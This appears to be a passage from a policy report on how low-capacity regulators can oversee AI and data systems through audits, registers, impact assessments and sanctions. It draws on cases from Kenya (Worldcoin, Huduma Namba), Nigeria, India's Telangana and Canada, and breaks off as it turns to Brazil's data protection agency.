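A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires audited a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta. The laboratory reconstructed the published method and found bias in the database and contamination in the training data. Cenfri suggests that data protection authorities should borrow expertise from financial regulators, which often know their sector's data better.

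Someone at the regulator must still decide what to test and judge the result. If nobody there understands the 0.94 figure, the office will accept it from a hired auditor as readily as from the provider. The argument therefore supports only a smaller claim, that a regulator needs a few people who can specify a test and read the result, the power to get the data, and some money for outside help.

A few analysts can't examine every system on the market. Suppose three analysts each need six weeks to examine one system and have 40 weeks a year for this work. Together they can examine 20 systems a year, which is 1% of the total in a country with 2,000 high-risk systems and not much better than Kenya's inspection rate. They can do good work on the systems they choose, but nearly all the others will operate without any testing by the state.

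### Telangana: an audit without access

Skilled people can also fail completely. Since 2016 the Indian state of Telangana has used a system called Samagra Vedika to help decide who qualifies for welfare. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) describes its central technique, entity resolution, in which software merges databases by working out which records belong to the same person. Matching that is too strict can let one person claim twice under two spellings of a name, while matching that is too loose merges different people's records, so a poor family may appear to own a stranger's car.

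Maher Bee was refused subsidised food after the system recorded her family as owning a car that they did not have, according to an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* puts the number of people wrongly denied food in Telangana at more than 15,000. Officials accepted that the system had made an error about another woman, Bismillah Bee, and then gave a different reason for refusing her.

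Amnesty International (2024) tried to audit the matching software, which the private company Posidex Technologies supplies to the state, but could not complete the audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say Amnesty was denied access to the system, so it published its method and human rights findings instead.

A reporter who asked for government files on welfare algorithms also failed to get them. According to the reporter's account for the Pulitzer Center, an appeal authority told the responsible official to hand over the files, but the official never did. Amnesty, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amnesty International urges governments to ensure automated welfare systems protect human rights*, says that buying such systems from private companies makes them harder for outsiders to investigate.

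An audit could have tested the claims the state makes in its defence. The head of its IT department said that the old in-person checks depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, which may well be true. Another official, in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, said that the system's "efficiency rate" had improved from 84%, that staff personally verify the cases of genuine beneficiaries whom it misses, and that the press had found only one wrongly excluded applicant.

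Amnesty had technical skill, independence and money, but it lacked legal power, which more engineers would not have given it. A regulator with a right to the records could have learned a lot without examining the software. It could have picked 200 refused households at random and sent clerks to visit them. If 20 were eligible, the true share of wrongful refusals would probably lie between 7% and 15%. The clerks would have needed a questionnaire and transport, and the regulator would have needed the state's list of refusals.

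### Are skills missing, or money?

Few people examine AI systems in poorer countries. Dias, writing for the non-profit Partnership on AI in February 2026, interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, who blamed expensive training, scarce computing power and the emigration of skilled people. Many certification bodies lack the staff to assess AI systems. Dias wants governments to decide what needs checking, set criteria for the checks, train people and strengthen the bodies that accredit assessors, with foreign money where necessary. If this diagnosis is right, a country that makes audits compulsory before it has auditors will get bad audits or none.

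Galdon Clavell and Magaard explain the scarcity of audits differently. In July 2026 they counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems over a decade in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, or about ten to fifteen by their strictest definition. By comparison, Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. They argue that "capacity follows funded demand", meaning that auditors will appear once somebody has to pay for audits. As evidence they cite their own work, which small teams did on modest budgets and which includes thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. They also cite the United States, where securities laws in the 1930s created the modern financial audit industry.

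*Open Veins of AI Auditing* discloses that Eticas sells audits and that Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. Its main recommendation, that funders make independent evaluation a condition of their money, would bring firms like Eticas a lot of work. This is a reason to be careful with the causal claim, though it does not make the claim false.

The count includes only published audits, so it may understate what auditors can do. Two of the three full audits that Eticas describes, for example, were never published. Even so, unpublished audits seem unlikely to close the gap between the count and 234 systems.

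New York City's experience is evidence against the simple version of the funding argument. The city requires employers to have their hiring algorithms audited for bias, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered published an audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite this figure themselves and blame the design of the law. Dias provides some evidence for the other side. One practitioner said that the companies in poorer countries that check their AI are mainly those with foreign clients, and that they do so because of rules such as the EU's.

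In Kenya, which is a small test of the question, the office missed its target of 50 inspections because some private organisations could not afford the auditors it had accredited. South Africa's trouble keeping skilled staff also seems partly due to pay. Galdon Clavell and Magaard probably have the stronger argument about work that a regulator can buy from outside. Dias is more convincing about the regulator's own staff, because a grant can pay for a test this year but does not quickly produce an official who can tell whether the test was any good.

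A funder can sometimes secure access too. An international institution had funded the child-welfare model, and its backing gave Eticas the broad access to data that Amnesty never got in Telangana. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020. Neither the ministry nor the funder published it, and Eticas does not know whether anyone changed the model.

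## Mandatory registration: the record of data protection authorities

An office whose three analysts can examine 20 AI systems a year must first find out which systems exist. The usual method is compulsory registration, which takes little more than a web form and a few clerks. Data protection authorities in several middle-income countries have required registration for years.

### What a register can and cannot do

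At a minimum, a register gives the regulator a name and address to write to. Kenya's outgoing data protection commissioner recalls in allAfrica's *Making Data Protection a National Conversation Was My Key Achievement* (2026) that when the office first wrote to institutions, some asked "Who are you?" A register can also bring in fees, help officials choose whom to inspect, and let citizens look up who holds their data.

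Registration cannot show that anything is safe, though a certificate makes this easy to forget. In January 2026 allAfrica reported that Kenya's data protection office had issued certificates to more than 15,000 entities, "signalling adherence to data protection requirements". A certificate shows only that an entity applied, paid and answered the office's questions, and Worldcoin was on the register when the office suspended it.

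Registration also differs from a licence. A licensing authority judges applicants before they may start and can refuse them on the merits, while a registrar records anyone who submits a complete form. Kenya's register has some of the legal force of a licence, because organisations that must register may not handle personal data until they do, but the regulator checks applicants much less thoroughly than a licensing authority would. According to *Data Controllers 360 Degrees Compliance Requirements* (2025), a guide from the Kenyan regulator, ODPC, applicants prove their size, which determines their fee, with a signed declaration of staff numbers and either audited accounts or tax returns. These papers could help an accountant catch a firm that understates its turnover to pay less, but they would not help anyone catch a firm that misdescribes what it does with its customers' data.

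An AI law would also need a register of systems rather than entities. ODPC's *Guidance Note on Registration of Data Controllers and Data Processors* (2024) defines Kenya's register as a list of entities. A bank appears on it once, whether it runs no scoring models or twelve, and its entry stays the same when it replaces one of them. A register of AI systems would give officials more information, but it would have many more entries, which would go out of date faster.

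### Kenya: a third of state corporations

The Kenyan office issued 6,965 certificates in 2024/25 against a target of 10,000. It blamed a "low response to comments by the applicants", according to the annual report published by the Office of the Auditor-General, meaning that staff sent applications back with questions and many applicants never replied. This shows that staff do read the forms, but it doesn't address the larger problem of firms that never applied.

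It is unclear how many organisations have registered with Kenya's data protection office. *Kenya's Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC's 2025–2029 Strategy* (Gichana, 2025) gives 7,223 for the office's first five years, while *Kenya strengthens data governance with new ODPC strategic plan* (Citizen Digital) gives more than 11,000 for the same planning period. The lower figure is hard to believe, since it would leave only 258 registrations for all the years before 2024/25. The counts may differ because some include renewals and others do not.

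The think tank KICTANet tried to estimate coverage in 2024. Mwanaspoti's *State agencies lead in non-compliance* reports that KICTANet compared 5,195 certificates with the 105,531 businesses listed by the registrar of companies over the same period, a rate of 5%. KICTANet concluded that at least 90% of the businesses that could register had not. The comparison is rough because many small firms are exempt, which overstates the gap, and the count of businesses seems to leave out older companies, which understates it. An EY survey reported in The EastAfrican's *Data firms hesitant to register with regulator in Kenya* (2022) found that 19% of firms had registered just two months after registration opened. Such surveys tend to reach larger firms, so the two figures probably describe different populations.

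KICTANet's figure for the public sector is much more reliable, because the government knows which corporations it owns. Only 85 of more than 240 state corporations, about a third, had registered. A clerk could identify the rest in an afternoon by comparing the list of state corporations with the register.

e-Citizen, the government's online services platform, may not have registered with the data protection office, even though the office collects registration fees through it. Mwananchi's *Data safety fears as Gathungu flags weak controls on e-Citizen* reports that the Auditor-General received no evidence of e-Citizen's registration in a special audit.

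The register does let the office detect lapsed certificates. In August 2026 it published a list of organisations with expired certificates and gave them 14 days to renew or face enforcement (Capital FM, *ODPC gives data handlers 14 days to renew expired certificates*, 2026). Continuing to operate with an expired certificate is an offence. This enforcement needs no technical staff because the database contains the expiry dates. But it reaches only firms that have registered, so a lender that never signed up would not appear on the list.

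The office seems to have relied more on complaints than on the register to direct its investigations. It audited digital lenders after receiving 1,030 complaints by September 2022, but had not published the findings when KICTANet wrote. In 2024/25 it completed 13 investigations against a target of 12, and attributed the extra one to cases it had opened itself because of the large volumes of personal data at risk. A register that recorded those volumes would be a good place to look for such cases, but the office does not say in its annual report where it found them.

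### Nigeria: a longer list

Nigeria has a much longer list. By February 2026 its Data Protection Commission had registered more than 38,677 "controllers and processors of major importance", according to Osuagwu (2026), in *Nigeria rakes in N7.2bn from data privacy defaulters, others*. The threshold for "major importance" is low. An organisation qualifies if it processes the data of more than 200 people in six months, according to Adeola Oyinlade & Co's *Understanding The New Data Protection Compliance Audit Regime In Nigeria* (2026). Organisations in thirteen sectors, including health, education and hospitality, qualify however few people's data they process.

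National banks, insurers and telecom companies register once, while primary schools and small guest houses must renew every year. The regulator therefore has the most up-to-date entries for the organisations that probably concern it least. The larger organisations must file a yearly audit return, which should make up for this if the regulator reviews it.

The commission had concluded 246 investigations by then, about six for every 1,000 registrants, and 11 led to significant enforcement. Osuagwu does not say how any of the investigations began.

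A better view of how the commission uses its register comes from a campaign in 2025. It sent compliance notices to 1,368 organisations, among them 795 financial institutions and 392 insurance brokers, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Targets 1,368 Firms in Landmark Data Protection Crackdown* (2025). Each had 21 days to reply. ALN's *NDPC commences sector by sector investigation on companies* lists what the notices demanded:

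- evidence that the firm had filed its 2024 audit return
- the name and contact details of its data protection officer
- a summary of its security measures
- evidence that it had registered

The commission should already have known from its own records whether a firm had registered and filed. Perhaps it had compared its register with the sector regulators' lists and was writing to the firms missing from the register, which would be a sensible use of it. Or it may have written to whole sectors and asked every firm for the paperwork. Either way, a firm could satisfy most of the notice with documents that have little to do with how it treats people's data. The most relevant document is the summary of security measures, which the firm writes itself.

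In October 2026 the commission's head said the year's audit filings and registrations were below 5% of the expected level, according to EconoTimes' *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level*. This percentage makes the total of 38,677 look less impressive, and it is more useful because it compares the entries with an estimate of how many there should be.

Juma and Faturoti (2025) judged in *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* that Kenya had made measurable progress in enforcement while Nigeria was still struggling with the foundations. If they are right, the length of a register is a poor guide to the regulator's strength.

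### Colombia and Turkey: more detail in each entry

Colombia registers databases, which is closer to what an AI law would need. A firm with separate databases for customers and employees registers both. It describes the kinds of data and the security measures, and later adds security incidents and the number of complaints it has received. An official could use these entries to inspect the firms with the most complaints first. The superintendence in charge has used the answers to publish studies of how many firms lack basic security policies. Firms report this information themselves, though those that admit to having no security policy are probably telling the truth.

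Decree 090 of 2018 limited the registration duty to public bodies and to companies and non-profits with assets above a threshold, then about 3.3 billion pesos (roughly US$1.1 million). Leaving out small firms gave the superintendence a list it had some hope of checking, but also exempted small firms with dangerous data, such as a five-person company that sells a face recognition app.

Turkey's register, VERBIS, is public. Organisations declare why they process data, who receives it, how long they keep it and how they protect it, largely by choosing from ready-made categories. These categories make entries easy to search and compare, but also easy to fill in without thinking, and two very different lenders can end up with nearly identical entries. Turkey also exempted most small firms and postponed the deadline several times, finally to the end of 2021.

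It is unclear how many investigations in either country began with a register entry. Registration is free in both countries, so neither authority earns fees from new entries.

### What the penalties are for

Turkey's data protection law of 2016 set a higher minimum fine for failing to register (20,000 lira) than for failing to secure personal data (15,000 lira). The maximum for both was a million lira. Colombia's law has no separate scale of fines for failing to register. Its superintendence can fine a private firm for any breach of the law, or suspend the firm's data processing, but it cannot fine a public body.

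Angola requires prior authorisation for some processing, and in 2023 it fined the telecom company Africell US$150,000 for not having it. That was more than all of Kenya's data protection fines that year combined, which Juma and Faturoti put at about US$124,700.

Regulators short of skilled staff pursue firms that fail to register because an official can prove in a minute that a firm is not on a list, and the firm has little to argue about on appeal. Proving that a firm misused data takes months. Fines for not registering may be worthwhile if they make more firms known to the regulator, but they are not evidence of how those firms behave afterwards.

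Kenya's data protection office does punish conduct. According to allAfrica, it bases penalties on the seriousness of the breach, the number of people affected, whether the firm has done it before and whether it has put things right. These cases tend to start with an individual's complaint, and the register only helps the office find the firm's address to summon it.

### Does fee income distort the regulator?

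Regulators collect a fee for each firm they register but usually lose money on investigations. In 2024/25, Kenya's data protection office spent about KSh 89 million on compliance, inspection, investigations and enforcement. It collected less than KSh 1 million in fines and about KSh 56 million in registration fees. An office trying to balance its budget would therefore hire more registration clerks and fewer investigators.

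There is little sign so far that it has done so. The government's grant of KSh 810 million made up about 93% of the office's revenue, and the office used only KSh 50 million of its own income for operations, the same as the year before. Its spending on compliance and inspection more than doubled in a year, but fees were too small a part of the budget to explain much of this.

That may change. According to Gichana, the office's plan for 2025–2029 costs KSh 12.64 billion and has a funding gap of KSh 3.675 billion, which the office hopes to fill through partnerships, more revenue of its own and a review of its fees. The gap averages KSh 735 million a year, about 13 times what the office collected in registration fees in 2024/25. At the average fee of about KSh 8,000, the office would need to issue about 92,000 more certificates a year to fill the gap from registration alone. It won't issue that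 many, but a director who has to pay salaries will be tempted to raise more money from registration.

Nigeria's accounts are harder to judge because the reported income is not broken down by source. Osuagwu gives a total of 7.2 billion naira from registrations, compliance revenue and fines, or about 186,000 naira per registrant. Nobody outside the commission can tell how much of this came from penalties for wrongdoing and how much from paperwork. The fee for filing an audit return ranges from 100,000 to 1 million naira, and late filers pay 50% more, so the commission earns more from a late return than from one filed on time.

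Targets are probably a stronger incentive than money. Kenya's office has an annual target for certificates issued, and its managers will be judged on it. Nigeria's commission points to jobs, and Ogundapo (2026), in *Nigeria created over 27,000 jobs in data compliance sector*, reports that it wants to reach about 500,000. Every form that a firm must pay someone to fill in helps meet such a target, whether or not the form protects anyone, so dropping a useless form would set the regulator back.

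### Two imagined registers

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 high-risk AI systems, 100 of them with a serious fault, and each country's regulator can examine 20 systems a year.

The first country has a complete register that nobody consults. Its inspectors pick systems more or less at random, so they can expect to find two faulty ones a year.

The second country has registered only 400 systems, and because careless firms are less likely to register, only 30 of the 100 faulty systems are among them. But each entry records what the system decides and how many people it affects. The inspectors draw all 20 inspections from the 60 entries with the most people affected. Those 60 include 18 of the faulty systems, so the inspectors can expect to find six.

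So inspectors who use the fields in a register with 600 systems missing find three times as many faults as colleagues who choose at random from a complete one. This result depends on my assumption that the systems affecting the most people are more often faulty. If the fields had no connection with faults, inspectors using the partial register would find only 1.5 a year, fewer than those choosing at random. A regulator should therefore check after a year or two whether the entries it thought risky were faulty more often than the others, and drop the fields that don't help predict faults.

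In the second country, firms can also avoid inspection by not registering if the regulator picks all 20 of its inspections from the register, and this problem gets worse with time. The regulator has to keep a few inspections for systems it finds by other means, and penalize failure to register heavily enough that firms are better off registering.

### What an AI register would need

Governments have tried public registers of algorithms, mostly for their own systems, and the main finding is that agencies leave systems out. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or developing. They named 433, of which 5% were in the national algorithm register, though agencies did not yet have a legal duty to publish there. Britain made its register mandatory for central departments in early 2024, and by January 2025 it held 33 records,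 according to parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Both are wealthy states registering their own agencies' systems, so a ministry in a poorer country should expect less complete registration from private firms that have something to lose by disclosing theirs.

The Dutch auditors found the missing systems by using their authority to question each agency directly. A small regulator can look for missing systems by comparing its register with lists that other public bodies already keep. The procurement office has records of which ministries have bought software, and the central bank has a list of every licensed lender. Customs records help with equipment such as medical scanners and face recognition cameras, but not with software that runs on a server abroad. Tax records of payments to foreign suppliers may be the best way to trace that software.

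The form should be short. Officials need to know who supplies the system, who uses it, what it decides, roughly how many people it affects, when it was last tested, and where the results are. More questions about ethics and governance would mostly produce text copied from a consultant's template. The entry should also give the name and telephone number of a person who must answer the regulator's questions, because a general mailbox is easy to ignore.

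Publishing the register lets outsiders help with checks without the regulator having to pay them. A trader refused a loan could see that the lender uses a scoring model, and a competitor could report a system missing from the register. Some police systems may need confidential entries, but the regulator should still hold those entries and publish how many there are.

Registration does not stop a harmful system unless a missing or false entry has consequences. The treasury could refuse to pay invoices for any AI system without a valid register number, which would give public agencies and their suppliers a stronger reason to register than any fine. The central bank could require private lenders to have an accurate entry for a model before they use it. A clerk can enforce both rules, but an analyst will still be needed to discover that a properly registered model rejects traders who would have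 repaid their loans.

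## Impact assessments: when they stop a deployment and when they are only filed

An entry in a register lets officials know that a lender uses a scoring model. To write an impact assessment, the lender has to work out before launch how the model could harm applicants and how to prevent it. A full assessment has five parts:

- a description of the system and its purpose
- an argument that the system is necessary and proportionate
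- the risks to the people it affects
- the measures against those risks
- a decision to go ahead, change the design or stop

Kenya's Data Protection Act requires an assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Joe Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021) reproduces section 31 of the Act, which covers the first four parts but not the decision. An organisation must submit its report 60 days before it starts and consult the Data Commissioner if the report shows a high risk, but the section does not require it to wait for her approval.

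An audit, such as the one New York City requires to check hiring software for bias, tests the system itself. A lender's impact assessment might list unfair refusals as a risk and staff review as the safeguard, whereas an auditor would run the model on past applications and count the refusals. An official can therefore read an honest assessment and still not know how often the model is wrong.

### Does writing one change what a firm does?

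The case for impact assessments is that they make people ask awkward questions while the system is still easy to change. If a team plans to store a photograph of every loan applicant, for example, someone has to explain in the section on necessity why the photographs are needed. If nobody can, the team may drop them. A written assessment also makes it harder for managers to claim later that they didn't know about a risk.

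The objection to impact assessments is that firms learn to write them without thinking through the risks. The legal scholar Ari Waldman, who has studied privacy work inside technology companies, calls this symbolic compliance. For example, a compliance officer fills in a template after the engineers have finished, rates every risk low or medium, and lists measures the firm was already taking.

Some evidence on who is right comes from the United States, where a 2002 law requires federal agencies to write privacy impact assessments. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared two departments that wanted to put radio chips in travel documents. The Department of Homeland Security examined the privacy risks much more seriously than the State Department did, which Bamberger and Mulligan attribute largely to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expert staff and some independence. The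 sample is small, but both departments worked under the same law, so the law alone cannot explain the difference. An assessment seems to matter when somebody who can hold up the project reads it, and in Kenya's two best-known cases that person was a judge.

### Worldcoin: an assessment that came a year late

Worldcoin's agents scanned people's faces and irises with a device called the Orb to prove that each user was a real person. New users in Kenya received cryptocurrency worth about KSh 7,000. Tools for Humanity, the business behind the project, has a US company and a German one, and it worked with a foundation in the Cayman Islands and with local marketing firms.

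Accounts of the case differ on who was registered and who sued. Two High Court of Kenya rulings, *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation (Worldcoin)* (2024) and *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), settle both points. The data protection office registered both Tools for Humanity companies but not the foundation or the local agents named in the 2025 case. The office brought one lawsuit, and civil society organisations brought another.

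According to Kenya's telecom regulator, the project began collecting data on 31 May 2021 without an assessment. The data protection office found out in March 2022 and asked the US company for its legal basis. The company's lawyers sent an assessment on 17 June 2022, more than a year after collection began. Comparing the two dates was enough to show that the company had broken the 60-day rule.

The office replied to the assessment six days later. It said that the contracts between the companies were unclear, that the companies had not identified the legal duties they claimed to be fulfilling, and that people's consent to sending their data abroad might not be valid. A lawyer could have raised all of these objections without seeing an Orb. The office told the US company to restrict its use of Kenyans' data for 60 days or until it had shown a clear lawful basis, whichever came later.

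In July 2022 the company said it had stopped scanning new users, but it called the 60-day delay disproportionate and kept its app running. Both companies applied to register in August. On 14 September their lawyers told the office by email that their clients would continue processing sensitive data despite its directive. The next day the office issued the German company a registration certificate, valid for 24 months.

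The US company did not receive its certificate until April 2023, nearly eight months after applying, because it had not supplied an income statement. But the office registered the other company while the office's own order to restrict the use of biometric data was unresolved.

On 30 May 2023 the office told both companies to stop collecting data. The public launch went ahead in July. More than 350,000 Kenyans signed up within a week, about a quarter of Worldcoin's users worldwide, according to *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The authorities suspended the project on 2 August, about 17 months after the office had first learned of it.

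A week later the office asked the High Court to order the companies to preserve the data while investigations continued. In September it cancelled both certificates and served an enforcement notice. Among other things, the notice required the companies to simplify their consent procedure, stop agents from operating users' phones, and get explicit consent before sending data abroad.

Justice Kimondo granted the preservation order in January 2024, but found that the office had not done "proper diligence" before registering the companies. The judge called the belated cancellation and notice "a poor stratagem to cover-up the negligence". By then the data was in the United States, Italy and South Africa, and the unregistered foundation controlled much of it.

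### The judgment and the deletion

Katiba Institute, which brings cases about Kenya's constitution, had filed its own suit in August 2023 with the Law Society of Kenya and three other organisations. In her judgment of 5 May 2025, Justice Aburili found that the companies and their local agent had failed to carry out the assessment required by section 31 and had begun collecting data before they registered. She also found that they had sent data abroad without showing that it would be protected, and had used the Orb without type approval, the telecom regulator's permission for a model of equipment.

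Justice Aburili also held that consent given in return for cryptocurrency was invalid. Brazil's data protection authority had objected to the same kind of payment a few months earlier.

The judge quashed the decision to collect the data. She banned further collection without an adequate assessment, or with consent obtained by offering cryptocurrency. She also gave the companies seven days to erase the data they held, under the commissioner's supervision. The Standard's *Blow to Worldcoin as court orders deletion of data* reports that the Director of Public Prosecutions had closed the police inquiry a few months earlier without any action.

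The office confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). That was more than eight months after the judgment. Katiba Institute welcomed the deletion and commended the office for ensuring that the companies complied.

A regulator can't easily check that a company has erased every copy of the data from servers on other continents. In allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026), the outgoing commissioner answers "It's a yes and no" when asked whether Kenya has enough control over data held by foreign companies, and says that limited local technical capacity weakens the country in negotiations with them. The deletion was a real result, but it depended partly on the companies' cooperation.

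### Huduma Namba: an assessment that did not exist

Katiba Institute had already won a case against the government on the same section. In March 2019 the state began collecting personal and biometric data for Huduma Namba, a national digital identity scheme. The Data Protection Act came into force that November. In January 2020 the High Court allowed the scheme to continue only if the state first put proper rules in place.

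Ministers launched the identity card on 18 November 2020, two days after the first Data Commissioner took office. They cited her appointment as one of the requirements they had met, but nobody had carried out an impact assessment. Katiba Institute and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai sued.

The commissioner opposed the applicants. Her lawyers argued that they should have complained to her first, and that section 31 created a new duty which could not apply to data collected before the Act. On 14 October 2021 Justice Ngaah rejected the second argument, quashed the decision to issue the cards and ordered an assessment, which he said the state should have done first.

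Ghai lost his part of the case. His data was in the system, so the law gave him a right to complain to the commissioner, and he should have used it or asked the court for an exemption. Katiba Institute had no data in the system and therefore no right to complain, so it could go straight to court. In 2025 the High Court of Kenya relied on the same distinction to let the Worldcoin suit proceed. Oddly, someone directly affected can find it harder to sue than a campaign group, but the rule has made such groups important enforcers of section 31.

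The 2021 ruling came after the government had spent KSh 10 billion and issued more than 10 million cards, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*. The government asked the Court of Appeal to suspend the order requiring an assessment. The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety* reports that the judges refused because suspension could not "undo what has already been done".

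The government had lost a case over the first scheme's missing assessment, but it again did no assessment when it replaced that scheme with another, Maisha Namba. Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* reports that the court halted the new scheme in December 2023. The court lifted the halt in August 2024, and the government had issued 1.7 million of the new cards by July 2026 (Diarra 2026, *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*).

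### Why the duty had force in court

The outcome of the Huduma Namba case depended on whether the government had done an impact assessment. The judge could decide that without knowing how the system matched fingerprints or how often it failed.

The Worldcoin case was less simple because the companies had filed an assessment in June 2022 and updated it in September 2023. They told the court that their opponents had not identified any specific fault in it. The judge did not go through its contents but accepted the evidence of the data protection office, which considered the assessment inadequate. The case against the companies also had simpler grounds, since they had offered tokens in exchange for consent, started before registering and never applied for type approval.

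Both cases needed someone outside the government to sue. The data protection office opposed the suit against the government's identity scheme and supported the one against a foreign company. Two cases do not prove a bias, and the office was barely a year old when the first ruling came. But a regulator will often find it hard to challenge the government that funds it. Kenya's constitution helps by letting anyone sue in the public interest, and such suits are spreading. In a case published by Kenya Law, a trade union asked the High Court in November 2025 to order the erasure of employees' biometric data, arguing that it had been collected without an assessment.

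The court's power to order deletion mattered because the Act's maximum fine, KSh 5 million, would have little effect on a company like Worldcoin. The fine comes to about KSh 14 for each of the 350,000 people who signed up in the first week, and Worldcoin had offered each of them tokens worth about 500 times that for a scan.

### Would it have worked against a complete but poor assessment?

Suppose the lender described earlier, whose model refuses 30% of reliable market traders, registers properly, pays nobody for consent, and files an 80-page assessment 60 days before launch. The assessment has all the parts that section 31 requires. It rates the risk of unfair refusals as low and cites the overall error rate of 5.3%.

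Katiba Institute would then have to show that the assessment is wrong, and the records that would prove it belong to the lender. Even if the institute obtained them, the lender could hire a statistician to defend the model. In the Worldcoin case, the data protection office cited an earlier ruling that judicial review is not the place to settle conflicting evidence, but told the court that this was no obstacle because the main facts were undisputed. In the lender's case the main facts would be disputed, so the lender would have a good chance of winning.

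The Kenyan rulings are therefore strong evidence that a court can act when an assessment is missing, but much weaker evidence that it can act when an assessment is bad. Identifying a bad assessment requires someone to examine its substance, and under Kenya's law the obvious candidate is the data protection office.

### Seventy-six reviews

The office reviewed 76 impact assessments in 2024/25, according to its annual report, published by the Office of the Auditor-General. It counted these separately from its 46 audits and inspections.

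Seventy-six reviews a year is about one every three working days and one for every 92 registration certificates the office issued. Many registrants do nothing risky enough to need an assessment, so the low ratio alone does not show neglect.

The commissioner's statement in the report gives the number of reviews but not how many assessments the office sent back or how many organisations changed their plans. The office found serious faults in Worldcoin's assessment within six days, yet the project still launched a year later, so the number of reviews alone does not show whether they affected deployment. The office could make its figure much more useful by also publishing how many assessments it received, how many it rejected and how many systems changed before launch.

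The 60-day period also limits how many assessments the office can review. At its 2024/25 pace, it completes about 12 reviews in 60 days. If 30 assessments arrive in that time, most of those organisations can start before anyone has read their reports.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Since 2020, Canadian federal agencies have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for new systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Staff answer about 100 questions on risks and safeguards, and the answers place the system at one of four levels. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. Agencies must publish the results.

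The scoring gives agencies a reason to rate their safeguards generously, and they supply the answers themselves. If a system earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the agency deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with a risk score of 55% would then drop below 50%, moving from the third level to the second, where no person has to make the final decision. The safeguards may still be real, and systems at the second level and above need a peer review.

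Coverage seems to be a bigger problem. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University counted about 300 uses of AI in the federal government, while the public list of assessments had 18 entries. Many of the 300 probably did not need an assessment, because they were older or did not affect decisions about individuals. Most of the published assessments are also for systems that agencies went ahead with, so they can't show how many projects a high score stopped.

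### Environmental assessments in middle-income countries

Environmental impact assessment has a much longer record. In 2004 Brazil's federal prosecutors published a review of 80 assessments and repeatedly found the same faults, such as missing alternatives, thin surveys and understated harms. Prosecutors tend to see contested projects, so the average Brazilian assessment may have been better than these.

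In South Africa, Luke Sandham and Hester Pretorius graded 28 assessments from North West province in 2008. Most were satisfactory overall, but the descriptions were better than the analysis of impacts. A later study led by Sandham compared reports from before and after South Africa tightened its rules in 2006 and found no general improvement. Both studies graded documents, so they are weak evidence of what happened to rivers or air. They suggest that more detailed rules don't reliably produce better analysis.

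Publishing impact assessments can be an easy way to expose the worst ones. An assessment for a bauxite mine in Ratnagiri, on India's west coast, described spruce forests because its writers had copied from a study of a Russian mine. Campaigners who knew the area could see that the description was wrong.

Kenya has also had a complete assessment fail on its merits. In 2016 the environmental authority licensed a coal power station near Lamu based on a full study. Residents appealed to the National Environment Tribunal, a specialist body that can weigh technical evidence. In June 2019 the tribunal cancelled the licence because of poor public consultation and faults in the study.

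The appeal took more than two years, but the developer had not built the plant, so the residents lost little by waiting. There is much less time to stop a software deployment. Worldcoin signed up 350,000 people in a week, and an AI system could reach as many before a tribunal had scheduled its first hearing.

### Waiting, suing and publishing

For AI, the most important feature of an impact assessment is therefore that the decision to deploy has to wait for the review. The law firm Michalsons draws a similar lesson from the Worldcoin judgment, advising companies to treat assessments as "pre-deployment blockers". Kenya's law has a waiting period but doesn't require approval, and Worldcoin's lawyers could announce by email that their clients would carry on. A small office can't make every system wait without creating a long queue, so it would have to apply the rule only to the uses it considers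 most dangerous.

The right to sue matters most when the government is the deployer or the regulator hesitates. It works best if outsiders can challenge the quality of an assessment before a body that can hear experts, as at Lamu. Assessments must be published so that outsiders can find their faults. But publication alone achieves little, and Canada's published scores give outsiders no obvious way to stop a system.

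Some of this needs hardly any technical staff. For example, the data protection office could refuse to register a company until the company has answered the office's objections to its assessment. To apply this rule in September 2022, the official preparing the German company's certificate would only have had to read the previous day's email.

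## Sanctions and stop orders after deployment

A regulator that cannot read every assessment before deployment can let most systems launch and act against the ones that cause trouble. Officials then spend no time on systems that run well, and they can rely on actual outcomes, such as refused loans, which are better evidence than predictions in a report. The drawback is that they can act only after someone has been harmed and the harm has been noticed.

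### Which tools need engineers

Regulators use complaints from the public and incident reports from firms to decide where to look, and inspectors then check what happened. A regulator can issue an interim stop order to halt a practice while the case continues, and can fine the firm when the case ends.

Clerks can sort complaints, and staff with basic computer security training can handle most incident reports. Inspections need technical staff when the fault is statistical, as with the lender whose model refuses 30% of reliable market traders. Stop orders mainly need lawyers, who only have to show a probable breach and a risk of harm. Fines take lawyers much longer, because the firm can dispute every fact and then appeal.

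Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, has used all of these tools, with very different results.

### How Brazil's agency grew

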